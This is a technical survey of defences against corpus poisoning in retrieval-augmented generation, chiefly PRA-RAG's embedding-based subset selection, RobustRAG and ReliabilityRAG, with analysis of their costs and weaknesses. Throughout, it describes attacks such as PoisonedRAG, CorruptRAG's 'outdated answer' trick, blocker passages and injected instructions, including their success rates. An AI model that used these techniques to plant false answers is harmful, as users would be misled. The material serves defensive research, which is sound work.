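# Choosing a Robust Subset of Retrieved Passages for a Language Model, and Its Cost in Answer Quality

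## Poisoned passages and the step between retrieval and answering

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches passages from an external collection and gives them to a language model along with the question to be answered. A language model on its own has no information about events after its training and tends to invent details on subjects its training covered poorly. A collection of news articles, company files or Wikipedia pages supplies some of the missing information, and its owner can update it without retraining the model. The search engines Bing and Google use RAG to write answers. The collection is also the method's weak point, because anyone who can add a page to it can get that page in front of the model. A defender then has to decide, for each question, which of the fetched passages the model should read.

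### From question to answer

A RAG system consists of a collection of passages, a retriever and a generator, which is the language model that writes the answer. Before any question arrives, a text encoder turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents a position in space, with texts of similar meaning close together. When a user asks a question, an encoder turns it into an embedding too. The retriever scores every passage by how similar its embedding is to the question's, using either their dot product or the cosine of the angle between them, and returns the K highest-scoring passages. K is usually small. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses eight by default when testing its defence against planted passages. The system then puts the K passages and the question into a prompt for the generator. The prompt in *PRA-RAG* instructs the generator to answer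 briefly from the context, and to reply "I don't know" if it cannot find the answer.

Tan and colleagues illustrate the danger with the question "What is the name of the highest mountain?" An attacker who wants the system to answer "Mount Fuji" publishes a text that names Fuji as the highest mountain. The text is close in meaning to the question, so the retriever ranks it among the top K. The generator then reads one passage that names Fuji, perhaps two that name Everest, and several about mountains that don't answer the question. The prompt doesn't show who wrote each passage. If the generator follows the planted one, the user gets the answer "Mount Fuji". Most models would have learned the correct answer, Everest, in training, and some defences rely on such knowledge to spot false passages. Models lack that knowledge when the question concerns last week's news or a company's internal rules,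 which is where people most need RAG.

Many defences act after the system has retrieved K passages but before the generator has read any of them. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGuard, a filter that fetches more passages than the generator needs, so that clean ones dilute the planted ones, and then discards those that are oddly worded or suspiciously similar to the question. PRA-RAG also fetches extra passages, but it judges them in combination and keeps one small group whose embeddings are close to those of most other groups. A robust subset is a group of passages chosen by a rule designed so that a few planted passages should hardly change the choice.

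### What an attacker can plant

In the threat model behind this work, the attacker can only add passages to the collection, and cannot alter the user's question, the retriever, the generator or the clean passages already there. (A clean passage is any passage the attacker did not plant, even if it is useless or false.) Adding passages is a realistic attack where collections draw on public sources. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) cites a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's documents, and also mentions fake news sites and insiders with access to a company's files. Tan and colleagues let the attacker study the retriever's parameters, since popular retrievers are public, but not the generator's. An adaptive attacker is stronger still, because it also knows the selection rule and tailors passages to it.

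Defences that choose a subset must also assume that only a small number ε of the K retrieved passages are poisoned. The usual requirement is an honest majority, so ε must be less than K/2. An attacker could exceed this limit, but the argument for assuming it is that planting many passages for every target question takes money and effort.

PoisonedRAG, the attack that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, plants passages that read like ordinary prose but assert a false answer chosen by the attacker. Each passage must rank among the top K for the target question and lead the generator to the attacker's answer when it is the only context. With five planted passages per question in a collection of 2.7 million, a system built on Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97 per cent of the target questions. This well-known figure comes from a test in which the system also retrieved five passages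 per question. On average, 96 per cent of the retrieved passages were poisoned, which left almost no clean passages for a selection rule to choose. When Zou and colleagues varied the number of poisoned passages among the five, the attack was less effective when more of them were clean.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes CorruptRAG, an attack that needs only one planted passage. The passage mentions the true answer, calls it outdated and presents a false one as the latest finding, which makes the clean passages appear outdated too. With GPT-4o-mini as the generator and one planted passage among five, one version of CorruptRAG succeeded on 97 per cent of questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. PoisonedRAG, also limited to one passage, succeeded on 69 per cent. CorruptRAG is the more instructive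 attack for subset selection because it succeeds even when most of the retrieved passages are clean.

A blocker passage is meant to make a system refuse to answer a question, rather than give a false answer. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) showed that a single blocker passage can do this for a particular question.

Attackers can also plant passages that give the generator instructions instead of stating false facts. Instructions are easier to recognise than false claims. When Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to screen the passages, injected instructions succeeded on only 6 per cent of questions, while CorruptRAG still succeeded on more than 90 per cent. PRA-RAG defends mainly against planted claims and leaves instructions to other methods.

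Work since 2024 has shown that PoisonedRAG does not represent attacks in general well, though most defences are still tested against it. Commercial systems cut documents into chunks before indexing them, then reorder the results with a second model, a reranker, which ranks passages higher if they contain an answer. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, found that with small chunks the best piece of a PoisonedRAG document kept a median of 32 per cent of the document's original similarity to the question, while a piece needed about 70 per cent to survive reranking. The original PoisonedRAG texts are about thirty words plus the question and would probably fit inside one chunk, so the finding applies mostly to longer documents. The finding is also little assurance of safety, because an attack that Nie and colleagues designed with chunking in mind kept 81 per cent.

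Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, point out that the published PoisonedRAG code puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every planted passage, so a filter can learn to detect the question while missing the falsehood. When they removed the question from PoisonedRAG's original passages and changed nothing else, the retriever still fetched 93 per cent of them, but the share that their re-implementation of RAGuard failed to catch rose from 19 to 76 per cent. At least eight of the 21 published defence evaluations they examined used poison that contained the question. PRA-RAG is among the 21, but without released code they could not determine whether its poison did too. Its low attack success rates therefore deserve some caution until someone repeats the tests with the question removed.

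### Measuring protection and its price

Researchers judge a defence by several shares of the test questions:

- **Clean accuracy** is the share that the system answers correctly when no passage is poisoned.
- **Accuracy under attack** is the share that it answers correctly when some passages are.
- **Attack success rate (ASR)** is the share of attacked questions on which it gives the attacker's answer.
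- **Utility cost** is clean accuracy without the selection step minus clean accuracy with it. A system that falls from 70 to 64 per cent when its operator switches the step on has a utility cost of six points.

The operator pays the utility cost on every question, attacked or not.

Papers differ in how they recognise an answer. Zou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the exact text of the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the response, and *GuardRAG* (2026), which describes a recent filter, applies the same test to both true and false answers. Under that test, a response that mentions Fuji only to reject it in favour of Everest counts as both a correct answer and a successful attack. Tan and colleagues ask GPT-4o whether the response means the same as the reference answer, which avoids this problem but adds GPT-4o's own mistakes. Small differences between papers' results therefore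 mean little.

*GuardRAG* also reports the share of clean passages that the filter wrongly removes. This is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't measure how much answer quality drops. The filter may remove four clean passages without harm if none of them mentions the answer, but the answer can be lost entirely if the filter removes the only passage that does.

ASR is a poor measure of a defence on its own, because a system that replies "I don't know" to everything has an ASR of zero against PoisonedRAG and is useless. Against a blocker passage, that reply is what the attacker wants. Milder versions of this problem occur in practice. The comparison by Tan and colleagues included InstructRAG, a defence that prompts the generator to reason about which passages are misleading. With the open model Vicuna-7B on Natural Questions, it lowered the ASR from 45 to 11 per cent. Accuracy under attack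 also fell, from 31 to 10 per cent, so roughly four in five questions got neither the true answer nor the attacker's.

To rule out such empty victories, Tan and colleagues state the aim of a defence as a constrained minimisation:

minimise over F: ASR(LLM(q, F(X′))), subject to ACC(LLM(q, F(X′))) ≥ θ

Here q is the question, X′ is the set of K retrieved passages including the poisoned ones, and F is the defence, which turns that set into what the generator reads. LLM(q, F(X′)) is the resulting answer, ACC is accuracy, and θ is the lowest accuracy the user will accept. The best defence is the one with the lowest attack success rate (ASR) among those that keep accuracy at or above θ, a constraint that rules out refusing every question.

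Both terms in the constraint refer to X′, the poisoned set, so a defence could meet the floor under attack and still lose any amount of accuracy on the far more common questions that nobody has attacked. The constraint also states a goal more than a procedure, since PRA-RAG's algorithm does not take θ as an input. The algorithm picks its subset from the embeddings, and accuracy was measured afterwards.

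The experiments on subset selection use a few question sets, and the first three below come from the original PoisonedRAG tests. *Divide and Doubt* (2026), which presents a newer attack and tests it against eight defences, still uses the same Wikipedia collections.

- **Natural Questions (NQ)** contains questions that people typed into Google, with a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages.
- **HotpotQA** has questions whose answers require facts from more than one passage, with 5,233,329 passages from Wikipedia.
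- **MS MARCO** has questions put to Microsoft's Bing, with 8,841,823 passages from the web. (PRA-RAG's own table of datasets appears to swap this figure with HotpotQA's.)
- **RealtimeQA** takes its questions from news quizzes, so a model's training may not cover the answers.
- **TriviaQA** consists of questions by trivia enthusiasts.
- **Biography** asks for a short account of a named person's life, which has no single correct string to match.

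### Relevant passages, robust passages and the best available subset

A retriever chooses passages for relevance by scoring each one separately against the question. Attackers exploit this because it is easy to write a passage that resembles a question. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, planted five documents per question in a collection of about 5,200 scientific abstracts. With a common embedding-based retriever, documents that contained only the question reached the top ten every time. In a companion test that combined keyword and semantic search, the planted documents also displaced real evidence, and the share of questions with at least one relevant document in the top ten fell from 66 to 55 per cent. Rejecting documents that overlap too much with the question can remove the planted ones, but it may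 sharply worsen retrieval on a clean collection because good evidence also shares words with the question.

A robust selection method keeps or drops each passage based on how it relates to the rest, for example whether it contradicts them or lies far from them in embedding space. The aim is a selection that a few planted passages can hardly change. Such a method may never check whether the remaining passages answer the question.

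The standard for judging such a rule is the answer-best subset, the subset of retrieved passages from which the generator would give its most accurate answer. With K = 8 and subsets of three passages, there are 56 candidates, and a researcher with an answer key could in principle run the generator on each. An operator has no answer key, so the answer-best subset is useful only for evaluation. It is also a stricter standard than utility cost, which compares the defended system with one that reads all K passages. Irrelevant passages distract the generator, so the system that reads all K may be less accurate than it could be. A selection step can therefore have a utility cost of zero, or even improve accuracy, and still miss a better subset.

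The two kinds of subset are most likely to differ when few passages contain the answer, which seems to be common. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check the top five passages for 50 questions from Natural Questions, with no attack under way. For most questions, fewer than three of the five supported the correct answer. The sample is small and a model did the judging, but the result matters for any rule that relies on a majority of passages. Suppose that of eight passages about the highest mountain, one names Everest, one is planted and names Fuji, and six describe how surveyors measure peaks. Any subset that includes the Everest passage and leaves out the planted one would probably allow a correct answer. A rule that favours typical passages may well keep three on surveying, in which case the attack fails but the generator, following its prompt, replies that it does not know. Tan and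 colleagues acknowledge the general problem among PRA-RAG's limitations. They write that the subset it selects "may not always produce the optimal response", although they judge the effect on usefulness in their experiments to be limited.

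## Choosing the subset nearest the centre of the majority

PRA-RAG chooses passages by geometry alone. It relies on the fact that when few of the retrieved passages are poisoned, most small groups drawn from them contain no poisoned passage. A group that lies close to most other groups is therefore probably clean, provided the clean groups resemble each other.

### The selection rule

By default, Tan and colleagues keep three of the eight passages. The procedure runs as follows:

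1. Retrieve K passages, more than the generator needs.
2. Form every possible subset of n passages. With K = 8 and n = 3 there are 56.
3. Turn each passage into an embedding, and join the embeddings of each subset end to end, in the order in which the retriever ranked the passages. A subset of three passages thus becomes one vector, three times as long as a single embedding.
4. Measure the angle between every pair of these vectors.
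5. For each subset, find the smallest radius that takes in more than half of all the subsets.
6. Keep the subset with the smallest radius.

In symbols, the distance between two subset vectors u and v is

d(u, v) = arccos( u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) )

and the rule is

F(X) = arg min over z of R, subject to |{w ∈ V : d(z, w) ≤ R}| ≥ ⌊L/2⌋ + 1

V is the collection of subset vectors and L is the number of vectors in it. F(X) is the centre z of the smallest ball that holds a majority of them. When L is 56, the ball must hold at least 29. For each subset, the algorithm sorts the distances to the other 55 and takes the 28th smallest, because the subset itself counts as one of the 29.

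The algorithm also requires 2n to be smaller than K. Any given passage is missing from a share (K − n)/K of the subsets, which exceeds one half only when n is below K/2. So if one passage is poisoned, most subsets are clean exactly when this requirement holds. With eight passages and subsets of three, 35 of the 56 subsets leave out any given passage.

Concatenating the embeddings keeps the passages of a subset separate, whereas averaging would merge them. If all embeddings have the same length, the cosine between two subsets is the average of the cosine between their first passages, the cosine between their second passages, and so on. The retriever's ranking therefore affects the distances. A passage shared by two subsets does not directly raise their cosine if it comes first in one and second in the other.

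The embeddings come from the generator's embedding layer, a table that converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers. An attacker who has tuned a passage to the retriever may not have tuned it to these embeddings, although the embedding layers of open models are also public. After retrieval, the selection does not use the question.

Tan and colleagues adapted the rule from *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021), a method for protecting models whose output is an image or a set rather than a class label. Center smoothing adds random noise to an input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy, and returns the centre of the smallest ball that holds at least half of the outputs. In PRA-RAG, the subsets replace the noisy copies. Kumar and Goldstein preferred the centre of a ball to an average because changing any single output changes the average, but moving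 an outlier further from the ball doesn't change the ball's centre.

Finding the exact centre can be very slow, because the problem is NP-complete for distances in general. Kumar and Goldstein therefore considered only the outputs themselves as possible centres and took the one with the smallest median distance to the rest. PRA-RAG does the same with its subsets. The resulting radius is at most twice the best possible one. If the best ball has radius r, any two points inside it are at most 2r apart by the triangle inequality, so a ball of radius 2r around any one of them contains all the others. This argument works for the angle between two vectors, but not for the more common cosine distance (one minus the cosine), which doesn't obey the triangle inequality.

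### An example with five passages

A two-dimensional example is enough to show how the rule works, though real embeddings have thousands of dimensions. Suppose the retriever returns five passages, numbered by rank, whose embeddings have equal length and point in the directions 0, 4, 6, 10 and 60 degrees. Passage 5, at 60 degrees, is poisoned. With n = 2 there are ten subsets, and six are clean, which is just enough for a majority.

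In {1, 3} and {2, 3}, for example, the first passages are 4 degrees apart and the second passages are the same. The cosine between the subsets is therefore (cos 4° + cos 0°)/2 = 0.9988, so the distance between them is 2.83 degrees. The table gives each subset's distance from {2, 3} and the smallest radius around each subset that contains six subsets, including itself.

| Subset | Directions | Distance from {2, 3} | Radius needed |
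|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 0°, 4° | 3.16° | 6.00° |
| {1, 3} | 0°, 6° | 2.83° | 5.10° |
| {1, 4} | 0°, 10° | 4.00° | 4.24° |
| **{2, 3}** | 4°, 6° | 0° | **4.00°** |
| {2, 4} | 4°, 10° | 2.83° | 5.10° |
| {3, 4} | 6°, 10° | 3.16° | 6.00° |
| {1, 5} | 0°, 60° | 37.6° | 34.9° |
| {2, 5} | 4°, 60° | 37.4° | 34.8° |
| {3, 5} | 6°, 60° | 37.5° | 34.8° |
| {4, 5} | 10°, 60° | 37.7° | 35.0° |

The five subsets nearest to {2, 3} lie 2.83, 2.83, 3.16, 3.16 and 4.00 degrees from it. Together with {2, 3} itself, they make up a majority of the ten subsets, so its radius is 4.00 degrees. This is the smallest of the ten radii, so {2, 3} is chosen. A subset that contains the poisoned passage shares it with only three others, so its ball must also include clean subsets to reach a majority, which takes a radius of about 35 degrees.

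If the centre in this example could lie anywhere, the best one would correspond to a pair of passages at 3 and 7 degrees, with a radius of 3.00 degrees. No such pair exists, so the algorithm returns a radius of 4.00 degrees, well within the approximation's factor of two. If the retriever had ranked the 10-degree passage second instead of fourth, the algorithm would still choose the same two passages, but their radius would be 4.47 degrees.

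A plain average of all five embeddings would do much worse. It points at about 15 degrees, outside the range of the clean passages. If the attacker moved the poisoned passage to 90 degrees, the average would move to about 19 degrees, while PRA-RAG's choice would stay the same.

However, the gap between 10 and 60 degrees makes the task easy. A poisoned passage at 6 degrees would be indistinguishable from passage 3. Tan and colleagues plot the subset vectors from their tests and find that those with poisoned passages are clearly shifted away from the clean ones. But they ran each attack with its default settings, so none of the attacks was tailored to this rule.

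### What the generator receives

In many selection methods, the generator would now read the chosen passages. In PRA-RAG it reads none of them. The algorithm merges their embeddings into a weighted average and passes that on:

x\* = Σ sim(p, q) · Embed(p) / Σ sim(p, q)

Both sums run over the passages p in the chosen subset, q is the question, and sim is a similarity such as the cosine. Three passages with similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 to the question would get weights of 38, 33 and 29 per cent. In the five-passage example, the generator would receive a vector at about 5 degrees, which is not the direction of any of the passages.

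Tan and colleagues write that the weighted average helps against poisoned passages that resemble clean ones closely enough to get into the chosen subset. The averaging may help, but the weights probably don't. Attackers write their passages to resemble the question, so a poisoned passage in the subset would tend to have a larger weight than the others.

An open model such as Mistral-7B can take the averaged vector directly as input. Closed models such as GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-5-mini accept text but not vectors, so Tan and colleagues use Llama3-8B, an open model, to compute the embeddings and decode the average into text, which the closed model then receives as its context. They give no example of a decoded text, so it is hard to judge how much of the original passages remains in it.

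The paper also doesn't explain how it gets the single vector per passage that the formula uses from an embedding layer that produces one vector per token. The usual way is to average the token vectors. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) analyses such averages under a simple model in which each word of a text is drawn independently from a mixture of topics. The expected embedding of a text is then the same mixture of the topics' average embeddings, so it reflects which topics the text covers and in what proportions. If PRA-RAG averages over tokens too, it loses word order, so "Everest is higher than Fuji" and "Fuji is higher than Everest" would have practically the same embedding.

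### Averaging compared with passing on the text

Tan and colleagues also tested a variant, PRA-RAG-cat, that selects the same subset but gives the generator the passages themselves, one after another. They compared the two methods under PoisonedRAG with two generators, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, on three question sets. The ASR was 2 to 13 per cent with the text and 0 to 3 per cent with the average, which had the lower rate in all six comparisons. Their results only partly support their claim that averaging also gives higher accuracy. Accuracy under attack was higher with the average in three of the six comparisons, and clean accuracy in two.

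Since both versions select the same passages, the lower ASR must come from the averaging. The largest drop, from 13 per cent to zero, was for Vicuna-7B on HotpotQA. The most likely explanation is that the poisoned passage sometimes gets into the chosen subset, and averaging it with two clean ones destroys the false claim. Some of the 13 per cent may also be cases where the generator reached the attacker's answer without the poisoned passage. If the explanation is right, PRA-RAG protects against poisoning both by selecting passages and by averaging them, and the averaging works by losing detail. It would also lose a true claim that appears in only one of the three passages.

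It is also uncertain how much the selection itself contributes. With one poisoned passage among eight, three passages picked at random would include it three times in eight. Tan and colleagues did not report results for such random subsets. Testing them, both with the passages' text and with their average, would separate the effect of choosing well from the effects of reading fewer passages and of averaging them.

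Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, give a formula for how far an average strays from the texts that go into it. For k embeddings of length one, with equal weights,

C_mean = 1 − √(1 − ((k − 1)/k) · C_pair)

C_pair is the average cosine distance between two of the texts, and C_mean is the average cosine distance from a text to the mean. If three texts are 0.1 apart on average, their average distance from the mean is only about 0.03, but if they are 0.6 apart, it is about 0.23. The formula is only approximate for PRA-RAG because its weights are not quite equal. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in a real encoder when they joined ten sentences into one text and embedded it. The more the sentences differed, the further the text's embedding lay from theirs, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

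Averaging should therefore do little harm when the chosen passages repeat one another and most harm when they complement each other, as they must on HotpotQA. Choosing the subset nearest the centre does not always yield near-duplicates, so it can still run into this problem. In the five-passage example, the runner-up {1, 4} combined the two clean passages that differ most and lost by only a quarter of a degree.

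Embedding a passage may lose some details even before any averaging across passages. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 embedding models on retrieval tasks that depend on numbers in the text. Their average accuracy was 0.54, where guessing would give 0.5. Accuracy was highest, at 0.62, for decimals such as 0.5, and no better than guessing for four-digit whole numbers, the form that most dates take. These models were built for retrieval and were not the embedding layers of generators, so the result suggests a possible weakness in PRA-RAG but doesn't measure it. Still, a question such as "In what year did climbers first reach the summit of Everest?" would be hard for a system that passes on only an average.

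A generator can make some use of a passage compressed into a single vector. xRAG, an earlier system, trains a small network to convert a passage's embedding into one input vector for the generator. *Evaluating Compressed Memory* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested xRAG on TriviaQA and scored the answers by F1, a measure of how many words they share with an accepted answer. The score was 19.38 with no passage, 29.88 with the vector of the right passage, and 24.78 with the vector of a passage retrieved for a different question. The wrong passage's vector therefore gave about half the improvement that the right one did. The benefit of the wrong passage was less certain when the paper counted only whether an accepted answer appeared in the output.

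The result matters for PRA-RAG because Tan and colleagues report no such control, either with no passages or with the average from another question. Models learn many of the answers to Natural Questions and similar sets in training, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the fact came from the average. The published description of PRA-RAG also includes no counterpart to xRAG's trained network, and it is unclear how well a generator not trained to use such vectors can interpret one that corresponds to no token. A control with another question's average would be easy to run and would show how much of the accuracy depends on the retrieved text.

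### The cost of comparing every subset

The number of subsets grows quickly with K and n, and the number of pairs to compare grows roughly as the square of the number of subsets. Tan and colleagues measured the response time per question on a server with four data-centre GPUs. The table shows their times for Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, using all subsets and using a random sample of 200.

| K | n | Subsets | Pairs | Seconds, all subsets | Seconds, sample of 200 |
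|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 56 | 1,540 | 5.98 | not needed |
| 12 | 3 | 220 | 24,090 | 18.47 | 11.78 |
| 16 | 3 | 560 | 156,520 | 68.05 | 11.09 |
| 12 | 4 | 495 | 122,265 | 55.25 | 11.96 |
| 12 | 5 | 792 | 313,236 | 125.55 | 11.95 |

With K = 8, PRA-RAG was the fastest of the four defences in the paper's timing test. On Natural Questions, InstructRAG took 6.89 seconds. Astute RAG, which checks passages against the model's own knowledge, took 13.68 seconds, and RobustRAG, which generates separate answers from the passages and combines them, took 27.01 seconds. The test doesn't include an undefended system, so it doesn't show how much time the selection adds. PRA-RAG's advantage depends on the small K. With 16 passages and no sampling, it took 68 seconds, much longer than any of the other three defences took in the timing test.

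Much of this time is probably avoidable. The dot product u·v of two subset vectors is the sum of the dot products of their passages' embeddings, position by position. Sixteen passages have only 136 such products, counting each passage with itself, and the distances between all 560 subsets can be computed from them with simple arithmetic. As written, the published algorithm also recomputes the embeddings for every subset, which means 1,680 embeddings for 16 passages. If the code does the same, a cache would remove most of that work. The long running time is therefore a weak argument against the rule itself.

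### Sampling the subsets

Tan and colleagues reduced the running time in another way. When there are more than 200 subsets, the system draws 200 at random and applies the rule only to those. The time then stays near 11 or 12 seconds for Mistral-7B, whatever K and n are. But with K = 12 and n = 3, the time fell by more than a third even though sampling only cut the number of subsets from 220 to 200, so something else about the two runs must also have differed.

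Sampling works for the same reason that opinion polls do. If a ball contains a certain share of all subsets, a random sample will usually have about the same share inside it, and the accuracy depends mainly on the size of the sample rather than on how many subsets exist. Hoeffding's inequality makes this precise. Let q be the share of all subsets inside some fixed ball, and q̂ the share of a sample of m. Then

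P(|q̂ − q| ≥ τ) ≤ 2 exp(−2mτ²)

With m = 200 and τ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.037, so a ball that holds more than 60 per cent of all subsets will hold more than half of the sample at least 96 times in 100. Tan and colleagues conclude from this that the smallest majority ball in the sample is, with high probability, no larger than the smallest majority ball in the full collection.

The proof assumes that the best ball in the full collection contains more than a fraction 0.5 + τ of the subsets. This ball is defined as the smallest one containing a majority, so it usually contains barely more than half. If it contains the minimum of 281 out of 560 subsets, or 50.2 per cent, τ must be below 0.002. At that precision and the same failure probability of 4 per cent, the inequality requires over 600,000 draws, more than a thousand times the number of subsets.

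The conclusion is also only that the sample's radius is unlikely to be too large. The radius could still be far too small, and the subset at the centre of the sample could then lie away from the centre of the full collection. PRA-RAG computes its certified deviation, an upper limit on the effect of poisoning, from a similar radius, so an underestimate would make the system look safer than it is. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove a limit on how much the radius is underestimated from random sampling alone, so they rely on experiments and on an assumption that clean subsets cluster together.

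A random sample of subsets may lack the clean majority that the method depends on, even when the full set of subsets has one. With K = 16 and three poisoned passages, 286 of the 560 subsets are clean, or 51 per cent. In about four out of ten random samples of 200 subsets, clean subsets would not be in the majority.

Kumar and Goldstein included a safeguard that PRA-RAG omits. They usually drew 10,000 samples to find a centre, then drew a fresh batch to check how many fell inside the ball. If too few did, the procedure returned no output. A similar check would add little computation to PRA-RAG, because it would only need to measure the distance from the chosen subset to each of the others, not between every pair.

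Sampling did no visible damage in the experiments. Tan and colleagues retrieved 20 passages, four of them poisoned, and tried subsets of three, four and five with samples of 200, 400 and 600. The ASR never exceeded 3 per cent on any of the three question sets, even when 200 draws covered only about 1 per cent of the 15,504 subsets of five. Accuracy varied by up to seven points between sample sizes, but larger samples didn't consistently improve it. These results are reassuring about sampling, but they don't confirm the theory, because fewer than half of the subsets in these tests were clean. Something other than a clean majority must have kept the attacks from succeeding, possibly the blurring in the final average.

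## Choosing the largest set of passages that do not contradict each other

PRA-RAG compares passages by their position in embedding space, where a passage that names Everest as the highest mountain may lie close to one that names Fuji. Three other defences, RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG and RADAR, compare passages by the answers they lead to. In each, a language model answers the question from one passage at a time, so a poisoned passage can corrupt only the answer drawn from it. RobustRAG merges these answers into one, while ReliabilityRAG and RADAR use them to decide which passages the generator should read together.

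### Merging the answers

RobustRAG is the oldest of the three. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) note that a simple majority vote works for multiple-choice questions but not for free text, where "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" would count as different answers. RobustRAG therefore merges the answers by keywords or by token probabilities.

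The keyword version discards every "I don't know", splits the remaining answers into keywords and short phrases, and counts how many answers contain each one. A keyword survives if its count is at least

μ = min(αn, β)

Here n is the number of answers left, and Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3 for short-answer questions. The model then answers the question from the remaining keywords, listed alphabetically, without seeing any passage. Suppose eight of ten passages yield an answer, seven naming Everest and one naming Fuji. The threshold is 1.6, so "Fuji" is removed. But if only five passages yield an answer, four naming Everest and one naming Fuji, the threshold falls to 1 and "Fuji" is kept. The final prompt doesn't include the counts, so the model answers without the information that Everest had four times the support.

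The other version builds the answer one token at a time. At each step the model predicts the next token separately from each passage, and the system adds up the probabilities. Since no probability exceeds 1, one poisoned passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. The system adds the token with the highest total to the answer if it leads the runner-up by more than a threshold. Otherwise it uses the token the model would predict with no passages. This version needs access to the model's token probabilities, while the keyword version works with any model.

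Both versions lose information. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that keywords suit answers of a few words but can lose valuable content from a biography. If a person was born in Kathmandu and studied in Delhi, an alphabetical list of keywords may no longer show which city was which. Adding up token probabilities avoids this problem, but a detail that appears in only one passage will rarely make it into the answer, because the other passages add little to its total probability. Neither version can easily combine facts from different passages, and the tests covered only questions that a single passage can answer.

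The system can also put several passages in each group and answer from each group. Larger groups give the model more passages to draw on for each answer, but they also mean fewer groups, so one poisoned group has more influence on the final answer. Putting all the passages in one group removes the defence entirely.

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) argue in *ReliabilityRAG* that this loss of information is unavoidable when a system votes on keywords or tokens. Their method uses the separate answers only to test the passages, then gives the generator the full text of those it keeps. The generator can therefore combine facts from several passages and write long answers. Because selection finishes before generation starts, the selection step also works with any other way of producing the answer.

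### From answers to a graph of contradictions

ReliabilityRAG relies on a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that estimates whether one statement entails, contradicts or is neutral to another. The procedure for ten passages is as follows:

1. Retrieve the passages in order of rank.
2. Have the model answer the question from each passage alone, or reply "I don't know" if the passage has no relevant information.
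3. Remove the passages that led to "I don't know".
4. Run the NLI model on every pair of remaining answers, and draw an edge between two passages if the probability of a contradiction is at least 0.5.
5. Find the largest set of passages with no edge between any two of them.
6. If several sets tie for largest, take the one that comes first when their rank numbers are compared in order.
7. Give the generator the question and the full text of the chosen passages.

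The result of steps 2 to 4 is a contradiction graph, and the set in step 5 is what mathematicians call a maximum independent set. In symbols, the rule is

S\* = arg max over independent S of (|S|, −lex(S))

|S| is the number of passages in the set, and lex(S) is its place in the order used for ties. Size always comes first. Among sets of equal size, {1, 9, 10} beats {2, 3, 4} because 1 is smaller than 2, even though its other two passages rank near the bottom.

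Finding a maximum independent set is NP-hard, but it is fast for small graphs. A computer can check all 1,024 subsets of ten passages, or the roughly one million subsets of twenty, in milliseconds.

The quality of the graph depends on the NLI model. Shen and colleagues use a version of DeBERTa-v3, which they cite as 91 per cent accurate on an ordinary benchmark and 70 per cent accurate on one designed to be hard for such models. In their question-answering tests, they prompt the language model for "only keywords", so the NLI model often has to compare fragments such as "iPhone 14", though it was trained mostly on sentences. Still, its contradiction scores were usually close to 0 or 1, and moving the threshold anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8 made little difference.

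Step 3 is not part of the theory, and Shen and colleagues call it a convenience, but it matters in practice because irrelevant passages are common. In the earlier example of eight passages, one names Everest, one names Fuji and six describe surveying. If the NLI model labeled "I don't know" as contradicting "Everest", the six surveying passages would form the largest consistent set, and the only useful passage would be lost. If it labeled "I don't know" as neutral, all six would end up in the final prompt.

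But removing irrelevant passages also changes the balance between clean and poisoned ones. Shen and colleagues found the true answer word for word in an average of 26 per cent of retrieved passages for RealtimeQA, 31 per cent for Natural Questions and 19 per cent for TriviaQA. If one of ten passages is poisoned and the filter keeps it along with only three clean ones, the poisoned share rises from a tenth to a quarter. Clean passages must therefore outnumber poisoned ones among the passages that yield an answer, which is a stricter condition than outnumbering them among all those retrieved.

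### A tie that rank decides

Shen and colleagues illustrate the method with the question "What is the best-selling smartphone in the US in 2023?" Passages 1 and 2 lead to the answer "iPhone 14" and passage 3 to "iPhone". Passages 4 and 5, both poisoned, lead to "fakePhone". If the NLI model caught every contradiction between the true and false answers, {1, 2, 3} would be the largest consistent set. In the example it misses some, so {1, 2, 5} is just as large. The graph must therefore have an edge between passages 3 and 5 but none between passage 5 and passage 1 or 2.

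Both sets contain passages 1 and 2, so the system chooses between them only by the rank of the remaining passage. Passage 3 ranks above passage 5, so the system keeps the clean passage 3 and drops the poisoned passage 5.

The example is simplified. Passages 4 and 5 lead to the same answer, so a real NLI model would give them the same scores, but in the graph only passage 4 contradicts passage 1 or 2. An attacker could produce the same pattern by wording the two false answers differently.

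If the two passages in the tie had swapped places, with the poisoned one third and the clean one fifth, the same rule would have kept the poisoned one. The generator would then have read two passages favouring the iPhone 14 and one favouring the fakePhone, so the attack might still have failed.

Trusting rank is reasonable for web search, because search engines have spent more than two decades learning to demote manipulative pages, which makes the top position harder for an attacker to reach than the tenth. The argument is much weaker for a retriever that only compares embeddings, since Sung and colleagues found that planted documents can easily fool one. The experiments on ReliabilityRAG don't show whether high positions are harder to attack, because Shen and colleagues reordered Google's passages with a model that scores relevance and then put poisoned text at positions of their choice.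 For collections outside the web, they suggest other signals of reliability, such as citation counts for academic papers or the seniority of a company document's author.

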